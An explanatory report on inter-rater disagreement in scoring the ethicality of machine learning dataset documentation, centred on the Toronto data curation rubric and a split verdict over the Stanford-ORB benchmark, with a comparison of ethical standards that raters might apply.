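# Why raters disagree when they score the ethics of dataset documentation, and how rubric design reduces the disagreement

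## Dataset documentation and the rubrics that score it

Machine learning programs learn by finding patterns in datasets, which are collections of images, text, measurements or records. Researchers also use datasets to test the programs later. Dataset documentation is everything a dataset's creators publish about how and why they made it. It is usually spread across several places, such as a research paper and its appendices, a website, and the notes in a code repository. Anyone who reuses the data depends on this documentation. For example, they can't tell from a folder of labelled photographs who took them, whether the people in them consented, or which pictures the creators threw away.

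For years the field had no standard form for documenting datasets. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed one modeled on the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A dataset's creators fill in the datasheet by answering questions in prose, in seven sections that run from the dataset's motivation to its maintenance. Gebru and colleagues were responding partly to documented harm, and cited an earlier test of three commercial gender classifiers that were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. They intended the datasheet to give users enough information to choose suitable data, and to make creators think about their decisions while they could still change them. They opposed automating the answers because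 they wanted creators to do this thinking themselves.

### Ethics questions in a datasheet

The template in "Datasheets for Datasets" spreads its ethical questions over the stages of the work. An early version grouped them in a section called "Legal and Ethical Considerations", which was dropped after trials in which product teams tended to avoid the grouped questions. Under composition, creators now disclose data that might be sensitive or offensive. Under collection, they report whether an ethics board reviewed the project, whether the people in the data were notified and gave consent, the exact wording of the notice and consent, and whether those people can withdraw their consent. They also report any analysis of the dataset's likely impact on the people it describes. Under uses, they name anything about the dataset that could lead to unfair treatment or other harm, and any task for which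 it should not be used.

Prompted by outside lawyers, Gebru and colleagues also replaced questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones that creators could answer without making a legal judgment. A later template for data from online platforms, *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023), includes a more pointed question about whether ethical considerations limited the creation of the dataset and, if so, what the creators decided to leave out.

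The questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" don't specify what counts as an adequate answer. Gebru and colleagues described the list as neither complete nor prescriptive, told dataset creators to omit whatever did not apply, and did not want it used as a checklist. One team can answer the consent question in a line and another in three pages, and the template gives no basis for rating the longer answer higher.

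### From requiring documentation to scoring it

The lack of a minimum standard began to matter when documentation became a condition of publication. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, opened a Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 and required authors to submit documentation with their datasets. The track received 484 submissions that year and, according to NeurIPS (2025), 1,995 in 2025.

The policy has gone well if judged only by whether documentation is present. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 papers from the track's first three years with papers in data journals and found that 58% of the conference papers documented social concerns, against 12% of the journal papers. *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that 426 of the 497 papers accepted in 2025 had a retrievable file in Croissant, a format that lets software read a dataset's description.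 However, *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) criticises the track's policies for still mainly emphasising descriptive metadata, meaning facts about what a dataset contains and where to find it.

Reviewers had little guidance on how to judge whether the documentation was good enough. The track's review form required them to assess whether a paper gave "sufficient detail" on several matters, including "ethical and responsible use", but each reviewer had to decide what was sufficient. NeurIPS had reason to distrust that arrangement, because an experiment at its 2014 conference had shown that a different committee would have chosen only about half of the same papers.

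Teachers who mark essays have long had the same problem, and they usually address it with a rubric, a scoring guide that lists criteria and describes what earns each score. Each of these descriptions is called a score anchor. For a criterion such as "use of evidence", the anchor for the top mark might be "cites two conflicting sources and explains the conflict". If the anchor is only the word "excellent", each teacher interprets it in their own way.

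### The data curation rubric

Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues at the University of Toronto built a rubric for scoring dataset documentation in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (2024). They took their criteria largely from data curation, the branch of library and archival work that keeps data trustworthy and usable over time. They saw the rubric as the next step after datasheets, which in their view deal mostly with a dataset's contents. They wanted creators to account for their decisions as well.

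The rubric in that first paper has 19 elements in five groups.

| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Scope | Context, purpose and motivation; requirements |
| Ethicality and reflexivity | Ethicality; domain knowledge and data practices; context awareness; environmental footprint |
| Data pipeline | Data collection; data processing; data annotation |
| Data quality | Suitability; representativeness; authenticity; reliability; integrity; structured documentation |
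| Data management | Findability; accessibility; interoperability; reusability |

*The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024), the same team's second paper, drops integrity, leaving 18. The first paper covers 25 datasets from the NeurIPS track and the second brings the total to 60, all published between 2021 and 2023. Raters spent between 35 minutes and two hours on each dataset. Their toolkit contained instructions, a glossary, answers to common questions and two real datasets that the team had already scored, with reasons for the scores.

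Each element has two levels. Raters first apply the minimum standard, which a dataset passes or fails. If it passes, they go on to the standard of excellence and award full, partial or none. If it fails, the excellence score is "none" automatically, so anyone who reads the excellence scores alone can't tell a dataset whose creators ignored ethics from one whose creators did only the basics. (The toolkit is also careless with the label. Its instructions call the lowest excellence score a "fail", while its worksheet has "none".)

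The rules for awarding these scores are the same for all elements:

- Any amount or type of discussion earns a pass. Raters give a fail only when they find no discussion at all.
- At the excellence level, full means that the creators discussed every aspect the criterion lists, partial that they discussed at least one but not all, and none that they discussed no aspect.
- Raters judge whether the creators considered a matter, and leave aside how well they did so. Creators who admit that their sample is unrepresentative do not fail for it.
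- Only explicit documentation counts. Raters may not guess at the creators' reasoning, and they may not mark an element "not applicable". One of the toolkit's maxims is "Don't make excuses".
- Every score needs a comment that identifies the passage behind it.

Another maxim sums up the intended difficulty: "Minimum is easy, excellence is hard."

NeurIPS tightened its requirements between 2021 and 2023, but the median share of minimum standards passed by the last 30 datasets that Bhardwaj and colleagues scored went from 78% to 67% to 61% over the three years. Counting files would not have shown this. With only ten datasets a year, the scores are thin evidence of decline, and Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that they found no improvement.

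### The ethicality criterion

This report centres on the element the team calls ethicality. The wording here comes from the first paper; the team revised the criteria for 13 elements after its third round of scoring.

To meet the minimum standard, creators must discuss "how the benefits of creating the dataset outweigh any harms of creating it" and, if the data concern people, informed consent. The glossary bases the first requirement on the ethical principle of proportionality, under which a harmful side effect is permissible only if the good achieved outweighs it. For example, a surgeon may cut a patient's skin to save the heart. Informed consent means that participants understand fully what they are agreeing to and decide freely before the research starts.

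To be rated excellent, the documentation must go "beyond requirements listed in ethics framings", such as guidelines, policies and checklists. The criterion's one example is a discussion of other ways of making the dataset that the creators rejected because of potential ethical harm. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* includes a similar question about what the creators left out for ethical reasons.

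The minimum standard calls for a comparison of benefits and harms, but the general scoring rules grant a pass for any discussion. The toolkit's two worked cases follow the general rules. FS-Mol, a dataset of molecules for drug discovery, passed because its paper had a section on societal impacts that described benefits and because it held no human data. American Stories, a collection of text from historical US newspapers, passed because its creators mentioned harms such as offensive language and addressed consent in their datasheet. The comments on these cases include no comparison of benefits and harms, so a rater who had read only the criterion could reasonably have failed both. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that very few of the datasets they scored include an explicit comparison, and they recommend that NeurIPS amend its submission checklist to encourage one.

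The second problem is that the partial score is hard to apply to ethicality. The rule for awarding it assumes a list of aspects that a rater can tick off, and some elements have one. Excellence in accessibility, for instance, requires a communications protocol, a procedure for authorising users, and metadata that will survive the removal of the data. But ethicality has only one illustration and one requirement, that the creators went beyond the checklists, and it is hard to see what partly meeting that requirement would mean. American Stories received a partial score for "some additional discussion" of copyright and accessibility, and the worked case does not indicate what would have earned it a full score. Raters also cannot easily follow the instruction to ignore quality here, because going "beyond" a checklist is a matter of degree and the toolkit describes excellence as demanding a high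 level of criticality.

The rubric has no real score anchors for excellence in ethicality. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that in the final round of 30 datasets, fewer than 20% of papers earned a full or partial score at that level, because most creators who dealt with ethics did only what the checklists required. Without such anchors, the percentage depends on where each rater drew the line between a routine impact statement and something more.

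### Interpretative flexibility and plain error

Bhardwaj and colleagues call this problem interpretative flexibility. The more open-ended a criterion is, the more room competent raters have to read it differently and so to score the same document differently. In the first paper, for example, three raters disagreed about the ethicality of dataset 20 of the 25. The term comes from the sociology of technology, where Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used it in the 1980s to describe how different social groups find different meanings in the same artefact. Their best-known example was the high-wheeled bicycle, which athletic young men found thrilling and many other people considered dangerous.

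Raters may also disagree because one of them missed something, such as a paragraph on consent in an appendix. Bhardwaj and colleagues name overlooked documentation as one of the errors that discussion among raters can catch. A colleague can test for this by pointing the rater to the passage. If the rater changes the score, it was an error. If both raters agree on what the passage contains and still score it differently, the criterion allows both readings. The rule about comments matters so much because this test requires a record of which passage each rater relied on.

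Misunderstood vocabulary is a separate problem, and usually easier to fix. The team found that raters with a computing background took "reliability" to mean that a dataset would stay available and perform consistently. Archivists use the word to mean that the data truly represent the facts they stand for. The paper calls such words false friends. A glossary entry can settle which meaning applies, but someone still has to decide how much ethical discussion is enough and write that into the rubric.

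Some cases are hard to classify as either error or flexibility. Suppose a rater withholds a full score because the creators' discussion of rejected methods seems perfunctory. This is a mistake under the general rules, since raters are not to judge quality, but it looks like diligence under the maxim that excellence is hard. Because the toolkit supports both readings, retraining the rater would not resolve the disagreement.

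### Reliability and validity

The third meaning of reliability, which matters most for the rest of this report, applies to raters rather than data. It is the degree to which different people who score the same document reach the same result. Validity is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. Scores can easily be reliable without being valid. If two teachers grade the arguments in essays by counting the words, they will agree almost perfectly, but their grades won't measure the quality of the arguments.

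Raters can also agree on an ethics criterion without assessing how well a paper handles ethics. If they passed every paper with the word "ethics" in a heading, they would seldom disagree, but their scores would only show which papers had such a heading. The generous minimum standard in the data curation rubric has a milder form of this problem by design. The team wanted evidence that dataset creators had considered a matter, and a pass is fair evidence of that, but much weaker evidence that they dealt with it adequately. Bhardwaj and colleagues concede a related limit when they warn that documentation and auditing can become box-ticking instead of genuine reflection.

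Poor reliability reduces validity. When a dataset's ethics score depends on who read the paper, the score partly measures the reader. So the team had good reason to work on agreement, which rose over successive rounds of scoring. But raters could also learn to agree on a wrong score, for example by always judging that a paragraph of stock impact language goes beyond the checklists.

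## How three raters scored one dataset differently

*Stanford-ORB* (Kuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a computer vision benchmark made from photographs of 14 everyday objects, including a teapot, a gnome and a can of salt. Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the data curation rubric to it as dataset 20 in their first paper. The three raters disagreed about its ethicality at the standard of excellence, although photographs of such objects seem unlikely to raise ethical problems. According to the text of the paper, one rater awarded full, one partial and one none.

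The three raters were graduate students on the Toronto team. Two studied computer science, and the third came from the Faculty of Information and had worked as a data scientist in government. Other members of the team had conceived the rubric. The raters had used it in a training round of five datasets and a first round of ten before starting round 2, which included Stanford-ORB. The team did not introduce disagreement reviews until round 3, so the raters' original scores stood. They disagreed on 12 of Stanford-ORB's 38 scores (19 elements at two levels each), more than for any other dataset in that round.

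### The ethics statement in the Stanford-ORB paper

Stanford-ORB tests programs that do inverse rendering. Ordinary rendering starts with an object's shape, surface material and lighting, and computes what a camera would see. Inverse rendering works backwards from photographs to the shape, material and lighting. This is hard because different causes can produce the same picture. A dark patch on a can may be black ink or a shadow.

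Kuang and colleagues photographed each object from about 70 viewpoints in each of three real settings, and recorded the lighting by photographing a chrome ball that reflected the surroundings. Researchers can then check whether a program given photographs of an object in one setting correctly predicts how it will look in another.

Nearly everything the paper has on ethics is in a seven-sentence appendix headed "Societal Impact". Kuang and colleagues write that they believe the benchmark has no direct negative impact on society. They list benefits of inverse rendering, such as more realistic virtual reality and robots that understand scenes better. They then warn that extremists might use the technology to make deepfakes that spread misinformation or intimidate the public, and add that governments and researchers can eliminate these possibilities with enough supervision. They end by noting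 that the dataset contains only common objects and no personal information or hazardous items. They repeat the point about personal information in the paper's conclusion. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no datasheet or similar document to supplement the paper.

Statements like this are common at NeurIPS. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a review of impact statements from the 2021 conference, which found that authors tended to blame possible harm on malicious users and leave its prevention to others. The Stanford-ORB appendix likewise attributes harm to extremists and leaves governments and researchers to stop it.

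The criterion's one example of excellence is mentioning a way of making the dataset that was rejected on ethical grounds. Kuang and colleagues mention none. Even with such harmless objects, they might have had something to discuss, because two of the seven settings were outdoors, where a chrome ball reflects anyone who walks past.

### The raters' reasons

Bhardwaj and colleagues published paraphrases of the raters' comments in a table. After round 2, they also compared the comments with a "reference comment" that contains a score and a reason for it. The reference comment is written in the first person, by someone the paper does not identify. The scores below come from that table.

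| Source of the score | Score in the published table | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | None | The documentation does not go beyond standard ethics statements. |
| Rater 2 | Partial | The documentation identifies potential negative impacts. |
| Rater 3 | None | The dataset has no identifiable risk. |
| Reference comment | None | The documentation has no discussion of ethics beyond a typical statement of negative impacts. |

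The team thinks Rater 3 considered the dataset low-risk and so saw no need for its creators to go beyond the usual requirements. They classify the case as interpretative flexibility.

This diagnosis is plausible, but it does not explain why Rater 1 and Rater 2 gave the appendix different scores when both seem to have read it as an impact statement. The reference comment is also a weak answer key, because its verdict depends on using a "typical" statement as the threshold creators must cross, and the criterion does not define the threshold that way. The comment is best treated as a fourth reading, by someone who may have known the rubric better.

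### Conflicting reports of Rater 3's score

The published table lists Rater 3's score as "none", but the text describes "a full range of evaluations" in which one rater gave a score of "full". The version Bhardwaj and colleagues published at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has the same conflict.

Rater 3 probably awarded full. In the diagnosis, Rater 3 is the one who departed from the reference comment, and a score of none would have matched it. Under the team's definitions, a lone partial also counts as "no disagreement" when the other two raters agree, so none, partial and none would not qualify as an inconsistency, while every other example in the table does. The team's tally for Stanford-ORB includes two elements on which all three raters chose different excellence scores. Rater 3 also gave the highest score in each of the table's other three examples,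 which matters only if the rater numbers refer to the same people throughout.

In the text, the rater who awarded "full" was satisfied by the discussion of negative impacts, but in the table that reason sounds more like Rater 2's. Loose paraphrasing could explain the mismatch, but "full" remains an inference. Readers can check it against the original score sheet, since the team has posted its evaluations of all 60 datasets on Zenodo, a research repository.

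If the table is right, a reliability statistic would count Rater 1 and Rater 3 as agreeing, even though they gave the same score for nearly opposite reasons. One thought the creators had done too little, and the other thought there was nothing for them to do.

### Gaps in the ethicality criterion

Each verdict has some support in the rubric, because the criterion leaves several things undecided.

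Under the criterion, documentation has to go beyond "ethics framings like guidelines/policies/checklists", but the criterion doesn't name any. The checklist that many NeurIPS authors filled in asked whether they had discussed potential negative societal impacts. By that standard the deepfake warning meets a requirement without exceeding it, which is roughly Rater 1's view. The appendix looks better beside the documentation of other datasets. DGraph, a financial dataset from round 1, answered "No" to the checklist question. GLOBEM, a dataset about people's behaviour and depression, referred readers to a discussion of negative impacts that Bhardwaj and colleagues could not find in the paper. A rater who had just read those two might well feel that Kuang and colleagues had done more than usual. But the appendix looks thin beside the code of ethics that NeurIPS released in 2023, which covers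 discrimination, human rights and the environment, among other things.

Excellence in ethicality has no list of aspects, so Rater 2 could not have based the partial score on a count. Rater 2's reason, that the documentation identifies negative impacts, fits better under the minimum standard, which already covers harms. Rater 2 may therefore have credited the same passage twice, or may have thought partial was a fair mark for a decent but ordinary statement. Unsure raters also have a statistical reason to be comfortable with partial, since the team disregards it in its count whenever the other two raters agree.

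The minimum standard requires creators to discuss consent only if the data concern people. The standard of excellence has no such condition, and raters using the toolkit cannot answer "not applicable". A rater who believes that a low-risk dataset needs nothing more must still choose a score, and could justify either the highest or the lowest. A hygiene form that asks whether a kitchen stores raw meat separately creates the same problem in a vegetarian restaurant. One inspector ticks "yes" because nothing is out of place, and another ticks "no" because there is no separate shelf.

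The maxim "Don't make excuses" does not clearly settle the matter. It means raters shouldn't treat missing documentation as unnecessary, but it applies only when creators have written nothing, and Kuang and colleagues did write that their objects were harmless. Rater 3 could therefore claim to be relying on explicit documentation, as the rules require. The raters also may not have had the maxim at the time, since the toolkit's answers to common questions describe it as an addition and do not date it.

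**Which harms count.** The minimum standard concerns the harms of "creating" a dataset, and the example of excellence concerns methods of creating it. Deepfakes would come from later uses of the technology that the dataset helps to improve. Kuang and colleagues make this distinction when they deny any direct harm from the benchmark and then discuss misuse of inverse rendering. Rater 3's remark that there is no identifiable risk "in this dataset" is reasonable if only the photographs count, but hard to defend if later uses count too, because the creators identified such a risk in their appendix.

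**Whether raters may judge quality.** The rule against judging quality conflicts with the toolkit's demand for criticality when raters score the appendix, where Kuang and colleagues write that governments and researchers can eliminate malicious uses. Many readers would find this much too optimistic, a reaction that raters have to ignore under the general rules but act on when looking for criticality. Even Rater 1's complaint that the statement is standard involves some judgment of quality, because a rater can recognise boilerplate only by comparing it with other statements.

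The raters also lacked the toolkit's two worked cases, which come from datasets the team did not score until round 3. One of these, a collection of molecules called FS-Mol, might have helped. It has an impact section similar to Stanford-ORB's and also contains no human data. FS-Mol received the lowest excellence score because its creators discussed ethics only in the impact section. If raters treated it as a precedent, they would give Stanford-ORB the same score, but their agreement would not show that the precedent sets the right threshold.

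### Three other causes of inconsistent ratings

Bhardwaj and colleagues trace other inconsistent scores from round 2 to false friends, depth of analysis and scoping. They describe their list of causes as illustrative, not complete.

The raters disagreed about the reliability of RefinedWeb, a huge collection of web text for training language models, because "reliability" is a false friend, a word that two fields use in different senses. To be excellent, the documentation had to explain how the data would keep representing the facts accurately when other people reused the dataset. Rater 3 scored it "full" because the dataset had a permanent identifier and a maintenance plan. Rater 1 scored it "partial" because of the datasheet's maintenance section, and Rater 2 scored it "none" because nothing there dealt with reliability in reuse. The reference comment supports Rater 2's score. The scores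 are as far apart as those for Stanford-ORB, but the explanation is simpler. A maintenance plan is good evidence of reliability in the computing sense, but the rubric uses the archivists' sense, and raters who know this have little left to disagree about.

Depth of analysis concerns how far raters should investigate a technical claim. One example is interoperability, or how easily people can combine a dataset with other data and software. The three raters scored a dataset of brain measurements from Tufts University, stored as CSV files, a plain format for tables. Raters 1 and 2 failed it on interoperability because they found no discussion of how it would fit into other workflows. Rater 3 passed it with a full score because the relevant information was on GitHub, the site that hosted its code.

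The reference comment differs from all three raters. It gives the dataset a pass because CSV is a popular standard format, but not a pass for excellence, because the creators had not used standard vocabularies or explained links to other resources. A more expert rater could object even to the first pass, since a CSV file is little use to someone who doesn't know what each column means. Raters who share a definition of interoperability can still disagree here because they have different technical knowledge and stop checking at different points.

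Scoping concerns which parts of the work the creators have to document. RefinedWeb was also scored on the minimum standard for domain knowledge, which covers whether making the dataset required particular expertise. Rater 3 gave it a pass, citing skills in curation, web crawling and language processing. The other two raters failed it because the creators had not discussed the matter explicitly, and the reference comment supports their score. The documentation described curating text for language models as specialised work, but only as background to the problem, not as an account of what this team needed to know.

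The same difficulty arose with a dataset of Chicago police records. The raters weren't sure whether "integrity" applied to the records as the creators received them, to the processing, or to the finished dataset. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that creators follow a rule from archival practice in such cases, documenting everything they did themselves and pointing to other people's documentation for the rest.

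These causes overlap. Bhardwaj and colleagues link depth of analysis to interpretative flexibility, and Stanford-ORB also has a scoping problem, because the raters had no instruction on whether to consider deepfakes. A team that attributes the disagreement only to interpretative flexibility might debate how much discussion is enough and overlook that the raters were also considering different harms.

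### How to diagnose a split verdict

Bhardwaj and colleagues' use of comments suggests a general procedure, though they don't set one out themselves. Each rater answers some short questions in writing before any discussion, so that the most confident rater doesn't supply everyone's reasons.

1. **Compare the passages.** Each rater identifies the sentences that determined the score. The raters then read each other's passages and score again, to catch anything overlooked.
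2. **Compare the standards.** Each rater defines the key words of the criterion, says which work and which harms the creators had to cover, and completes the sentence "I compared this documentation with...". The answer might be a named checklist, other papers, or what the rater thinks a dataset of this kind needs.
3. **Compare the thresholds.** Each rater describes the smallest addition to the documentation that would have raised the score by one level. A rater who awarded full describes the smallest cut that would have lowered it. Asking for a specific change is more useful than asking how strict someone was, because two people who both call themselves strict may want quite different things.

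The answers can then be matched to a cause.

| What the comparison reveals | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A rater changes the score after reading a passage that a colleague cited | Oversight |
| Raters define a word in the criterion differently | False friend |
| Raters agree on the definition but checked the technical details to different depths | Depth of analysis |
| Raters disagree about which work or which harms the creators had to cover | Scoping |
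| Raters agree on all of these but use different standards or thresholds | Interpretative flexibility |

More than one row may apply. The raters' scores on other datasets can also help in choosing a cause, because a rater who is generous everywhere may just have a lower threshold, whatever the criterion. Rater 3 was the most generous in the three other published examples, but four hand-picked examples are too few to establish that Rater 3 has a lower threshold.

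For Stanford-ORB, the published comments answer only some of these questions. They do not cite passages, so Rater 3 may have relied on the sentence about everyday objects and missed the warning about deepfakes a few lines earlier. If so, an oversight explains part of why the scores covered the full range. The raters' standards are easier to infer. Rater 1 compared the appendix with standard ethics statements, and Rater 3 seems to have compared it with what such a harmless collection required.

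Rater 1 might have given a higher score if the documentation had described one rejected method, such as an outdoor setting that the creators avoided because of passers-by. Rater 3 wanted nothing further. Asking Rater 2 what would have raised the partial score to a full one would be the most informative, because neither the comment nor the criterion shows this.

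## Choosing which ethical standard the criterion applies

The Stanford-ORB raters could defend different verdicts partly because the ethicality criterion combines several ethical standards, drawing on proportionality, informed consent and existing checklists. The rubric also groups it with elements on reflexivity, the habit of examining one's own assumptions. Anyone who writes such a criterion has to decide which of these standards raters should apply.

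### Five standards applied to one paragraph

Suppose a paper presents a dataset of photographs, and its only discussion of ethics is this:

> We hope this dataset will lead to more accurate vision systems. As with any technology, malicious actors could misuse such systems. We encourage everyone to use the data responsibly.

The wording is invented, but *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes real statements with the same structure, mostly about benefits with a short caveat near the end. A rater's verdict depends on the ethical standard and sometimes on what the photographs show.

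| Standard | What the rater looks for | Photographs of household objects | Street photographs with passers-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist compliance | Everything the venue requires authors to discuss | Adequate if the venue requires only a mention of impacts | The same, unless the venue also has rules about human data |
| Proportionality | Reasons to think the benefits outweigh the harms | Inadequate | Inadequate |
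| Research ethics | Consent, privacy and independent review | Nothing to assess | Inadequate |
| Effort scaled to risk | Discussion that matches the likely harm | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Reflexivity | How the creators' own position shaped the data | Inadequate | Inadequate |

### Checklist compliance

A compliance standard suits conference organisers because authors know in advance what to write, and reviewers can apply the rules without agreeing on a moral theory. When NeurIPS replaced its compulsory impact statement with a checklist in 2021, the chairs said that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, as Ashurst, Hine and colleagues recount in *AI Ethics Statements* (2021).

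The 2025 NeurIPS checklist covers more than impact statements. Authors must state whether their work conforms to the conference's code of ethics, whether the paper discusses positive and negative societal impacts, and whether they have safeguards for releasing anything with a high risk of misuse. If they studied people, they must also report whether an ethics board approved the work. They may answer "NA" on societal impacts if they explain why.

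The guidance also limits how indirect a harm authors must consider. Deepfakes are a legitimate concern for a paper that improves generative models, but a paper on a generic method for training neural networks need not mention them. Stanford-ORB falls somewhere between the two. NeurIPS still had a checklist in 2026. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), a study of papers that reviewers flagged on ethical grounds, cites it along with that year's handbook.

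Authors can satisfy a compliance standard with empty text. In 2020 NeurIPS told authors that theoretical papers could state "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some authors used that sentence without giving a reason. Rules also vary by venue. According to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), the computer vision conference CVPR only "strongly encourages" authors to discuss consequences. Conferences also enforce their rules after the research is over. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) criticises this timing because researchers have already settled on their data and methods by then.

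Another difficulty with the Toronto rubric is that it defines excellence as going beyond the checklists. When NeurIPS adds a question to its checklist, documentation that used to be excellent can become ordinary, so raters would need to know which year's checklist to use.

### Proportionality

Bhardwaj and colleagues take the proportionality principle from the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The doctrine concerns acts that have both a good and a bad effect. In its usual form, such an act is permissible only under four conditions:

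- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The person intends only the good effect.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The ethicality criterion uses only the last condition. On its own, that condition could excuse a team that copied private medical records in the hope of saving lives. The criterion avoids this result only because it also requires a discussion of consent.

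US research regulations set a similar test, requiring ethics boards to check that the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. A board can consider a protocol and a known group of participants, but the creators of a public dataset have to guess who will use it and for what. The dataset may also benefit some people and harm others. Misuse, such as making deepfakes, is even harder to weigh because it requires a decision by someone else, and philosophers disagree about how much that reduces the responsibility of the dataset's creators.

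The criterion requires creators to discuss "how" the benefits outweigh the harms, so creators who doubt that they do cannot honestly satisfy it as written. Few authors attempt the comparison. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, read 231 impact statements from NeurIPS 2021 and found two that claimed a net benefit. The one they quote offers only a belief that "these AI advances will do more good than harm". NeurIPS had told authors to concentrate on negative impacts that year, so they had little reason to compare. Still, a rubric that strictly required a comparison would fail nearly everyone and do little to distinguish better documentation from worse.

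### Research ethics

This standard protects the people in the data. It developed largely in response to abuses in medical research. Its best-known American statement, the Belmont Report of 1979, set out principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. For a dataset, the standard requires creators to document how they obtained consent, protected privacy and treated the workers who labelled the data. A rater applying it would skip the specimen paragraph and turn to the account of data collection.

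The organisers of NAACL, a conference on language technology, mostly applied this standard in 2021. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, they accepted seven papers on condition that the authors answered ethical questions or met certain requirements. In most cases, the authors had to clarify how they had handled human subjects and review by an ethics board. Such questions have fairly factual answers, so raters can agree on them more easily.

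However, research ethics covers little of what may happen after a study. Under US regulations, ethics boards assessing a study's risks should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A team could get consent from everyone it photographed and still publish a dataset that makes surveillance easier.

Consent is also hard to apply to material collected from the web, which may involve millions of people. For *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators, some of whom had worked on huge web collections. The creators struggled with privacy, copyright and consent, and reported that "there's no real guidelines" for these common problems.

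### Effort scaled to risk

Rater 3's apparent view has precedents. Ethics boards exempt some low-risk studies from review and give others a quicker review. Researchers who audit documentation sometimes limit their checks in a similar way. In *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024) looked for social concerns only in papers whose data represented people, which were 16.5% of the 4,041 journal papers in their sample. The 12% disclosure rate for journal papers is a percentage of that group only. If the team had applied the test to all the papers and found nothing in the rest, the rate would have been about 2%, so deciding where an ethical duty applies can change a result more than disagreement among raters does.

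The standard's main weakness is that someone has to assess the risk first. Creators have an interest in calling it low, and raters must rely largely on what the creators wrote. Risks can also be hard to see at first, even in a dataset of people filmed assembling IKEA furniture. One of the creators of such a dataset told Orr and Crawford that the team had trouble recruiting women. Most participants were students from the team's computer science department, and only a quarter were women. Off-the-shelf software for detecting body poses performed worse on the women than on the men. This concerned the team because the data might be used to develop robot arms for factories.

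### Reflexivity

A reflexive account of the IKEA dataset would start with that department. It would explain how the creators' surroundings determined who appeared in the data, and what the creators took for granted about clothing and bodies. It might also cover who had the power to refuse to take part and who had the power to decide what the labels meant. Supporters of this standard, including Orr and Crawford, argue that no dataset is neutral, because people make subjective decisions at every stage of creating one. Even photographs of household objects raise the question of whose households the creators had in mind.

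Nanayakkara and colleagues list reflexivity among three goals that NeurIPS might have had for impact statements, along with changing future research and reducing negligence and recklessness. They found that statements mentioned effects on society, but it was less clear that authors had thought much about their own values.

Raters using the Toronto rubric already score much of this separately, under "context awareness". For that element, they look for a positionality statement, in which researchers disclose their background and beliefs, or a similar reflection. FS-Mol, the molecule dataset in the toolkit, passed on ethicality but failed on context awareness. A rater who also decided it couldn't be excellent on ethicality because it lacked reflexivity would penalise the same omission twice.

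Reflexivity is also easy to imitate. A positionality statement can become as routine as a warning about malicious actors, and raters can't tell whether it is sincere. Even a team that writes frankly about its own privilege may have photographed people without asking them.

### Why the word "ethical" does not choose among them

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. These are terms of praise for something with several parts, and people rank the parts differently. One person thinks democracy is mainly about voting out bad governments, and another, mainly about equal participation. Each knows that others use the word differently, and each can give good reasons for their own use.

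"Ethical" can mean different things to different people, and so can narrower words such as "fair". Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who had created datasets intended to be fair and let them define the word. Some definitions concerned whom the data represented, some the treatment of workers and data subjects, and some open access to the finished dataset. One participant said the literature contained more than two dozen definitions of fairness. A dataset can satisfy one definition and fail another, for example by paying its workers well while excluding people from most of the world.

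A glossary is therefore less useful here than it was for "reliability". If a glossary defined "ethical" as "compliant with the checklist", many raters would think the definition was wrong.

Critics of Gallie object that people who apply a word by different standards may be using two concepts with the same name, as when one person uses "bank" to mean the side of a river and another uses it to mean a place that holds money. Gallie answered that the parties share an original example whose authority they all accept. Such an example is hard to find for dataset documentation because the ethical standards applied to it have different origins. Medical scandals influenced research ethics, Catholic moral theology influenced proportionality, and social theory influenced reflexivity.

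In 2011, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed testing a dispute by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "ethicality", the Stanford-ORB raters could probably agree that the appendix resembles many others, mentions deepfakes and describes harmless objects, but they would still disagree about which of these facts deserves credit. The critics are right that part of the dispute is verbal, and plainer wording would remove that part. The rest depends on the purpose of the audit, which raters cannot work out from the document.

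### Authors interpret the same requirement differently

NeurIPS created a natural test of this in 2020, when it required an impact statement in every paper but gave little guidance on what to write. Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words and ranged from two words ("Not applicable") to 4,337 words, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

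The authors clearly understood the task differently. Some discussed only benefits to society, and others only the effects on their own technical field. Some considered only harms that their work newly introduced, or only immediate effects, such as those within six months. Others wrote about reproducibility.

About 10% of papers effectively declined to discuss impacts. The share was 25% in theory and 1% in research on the social aspects of machine learning, as one would expect if authors scaled their effort to the risk. But three-quarters of the theory papers discussed impacts even though NeurIPS had said that very theoretical work didn't need to. Ashurst and colleagues counted 185 statements as refusals, but 45 of these were ambiguous cases that they decided on balance to include.

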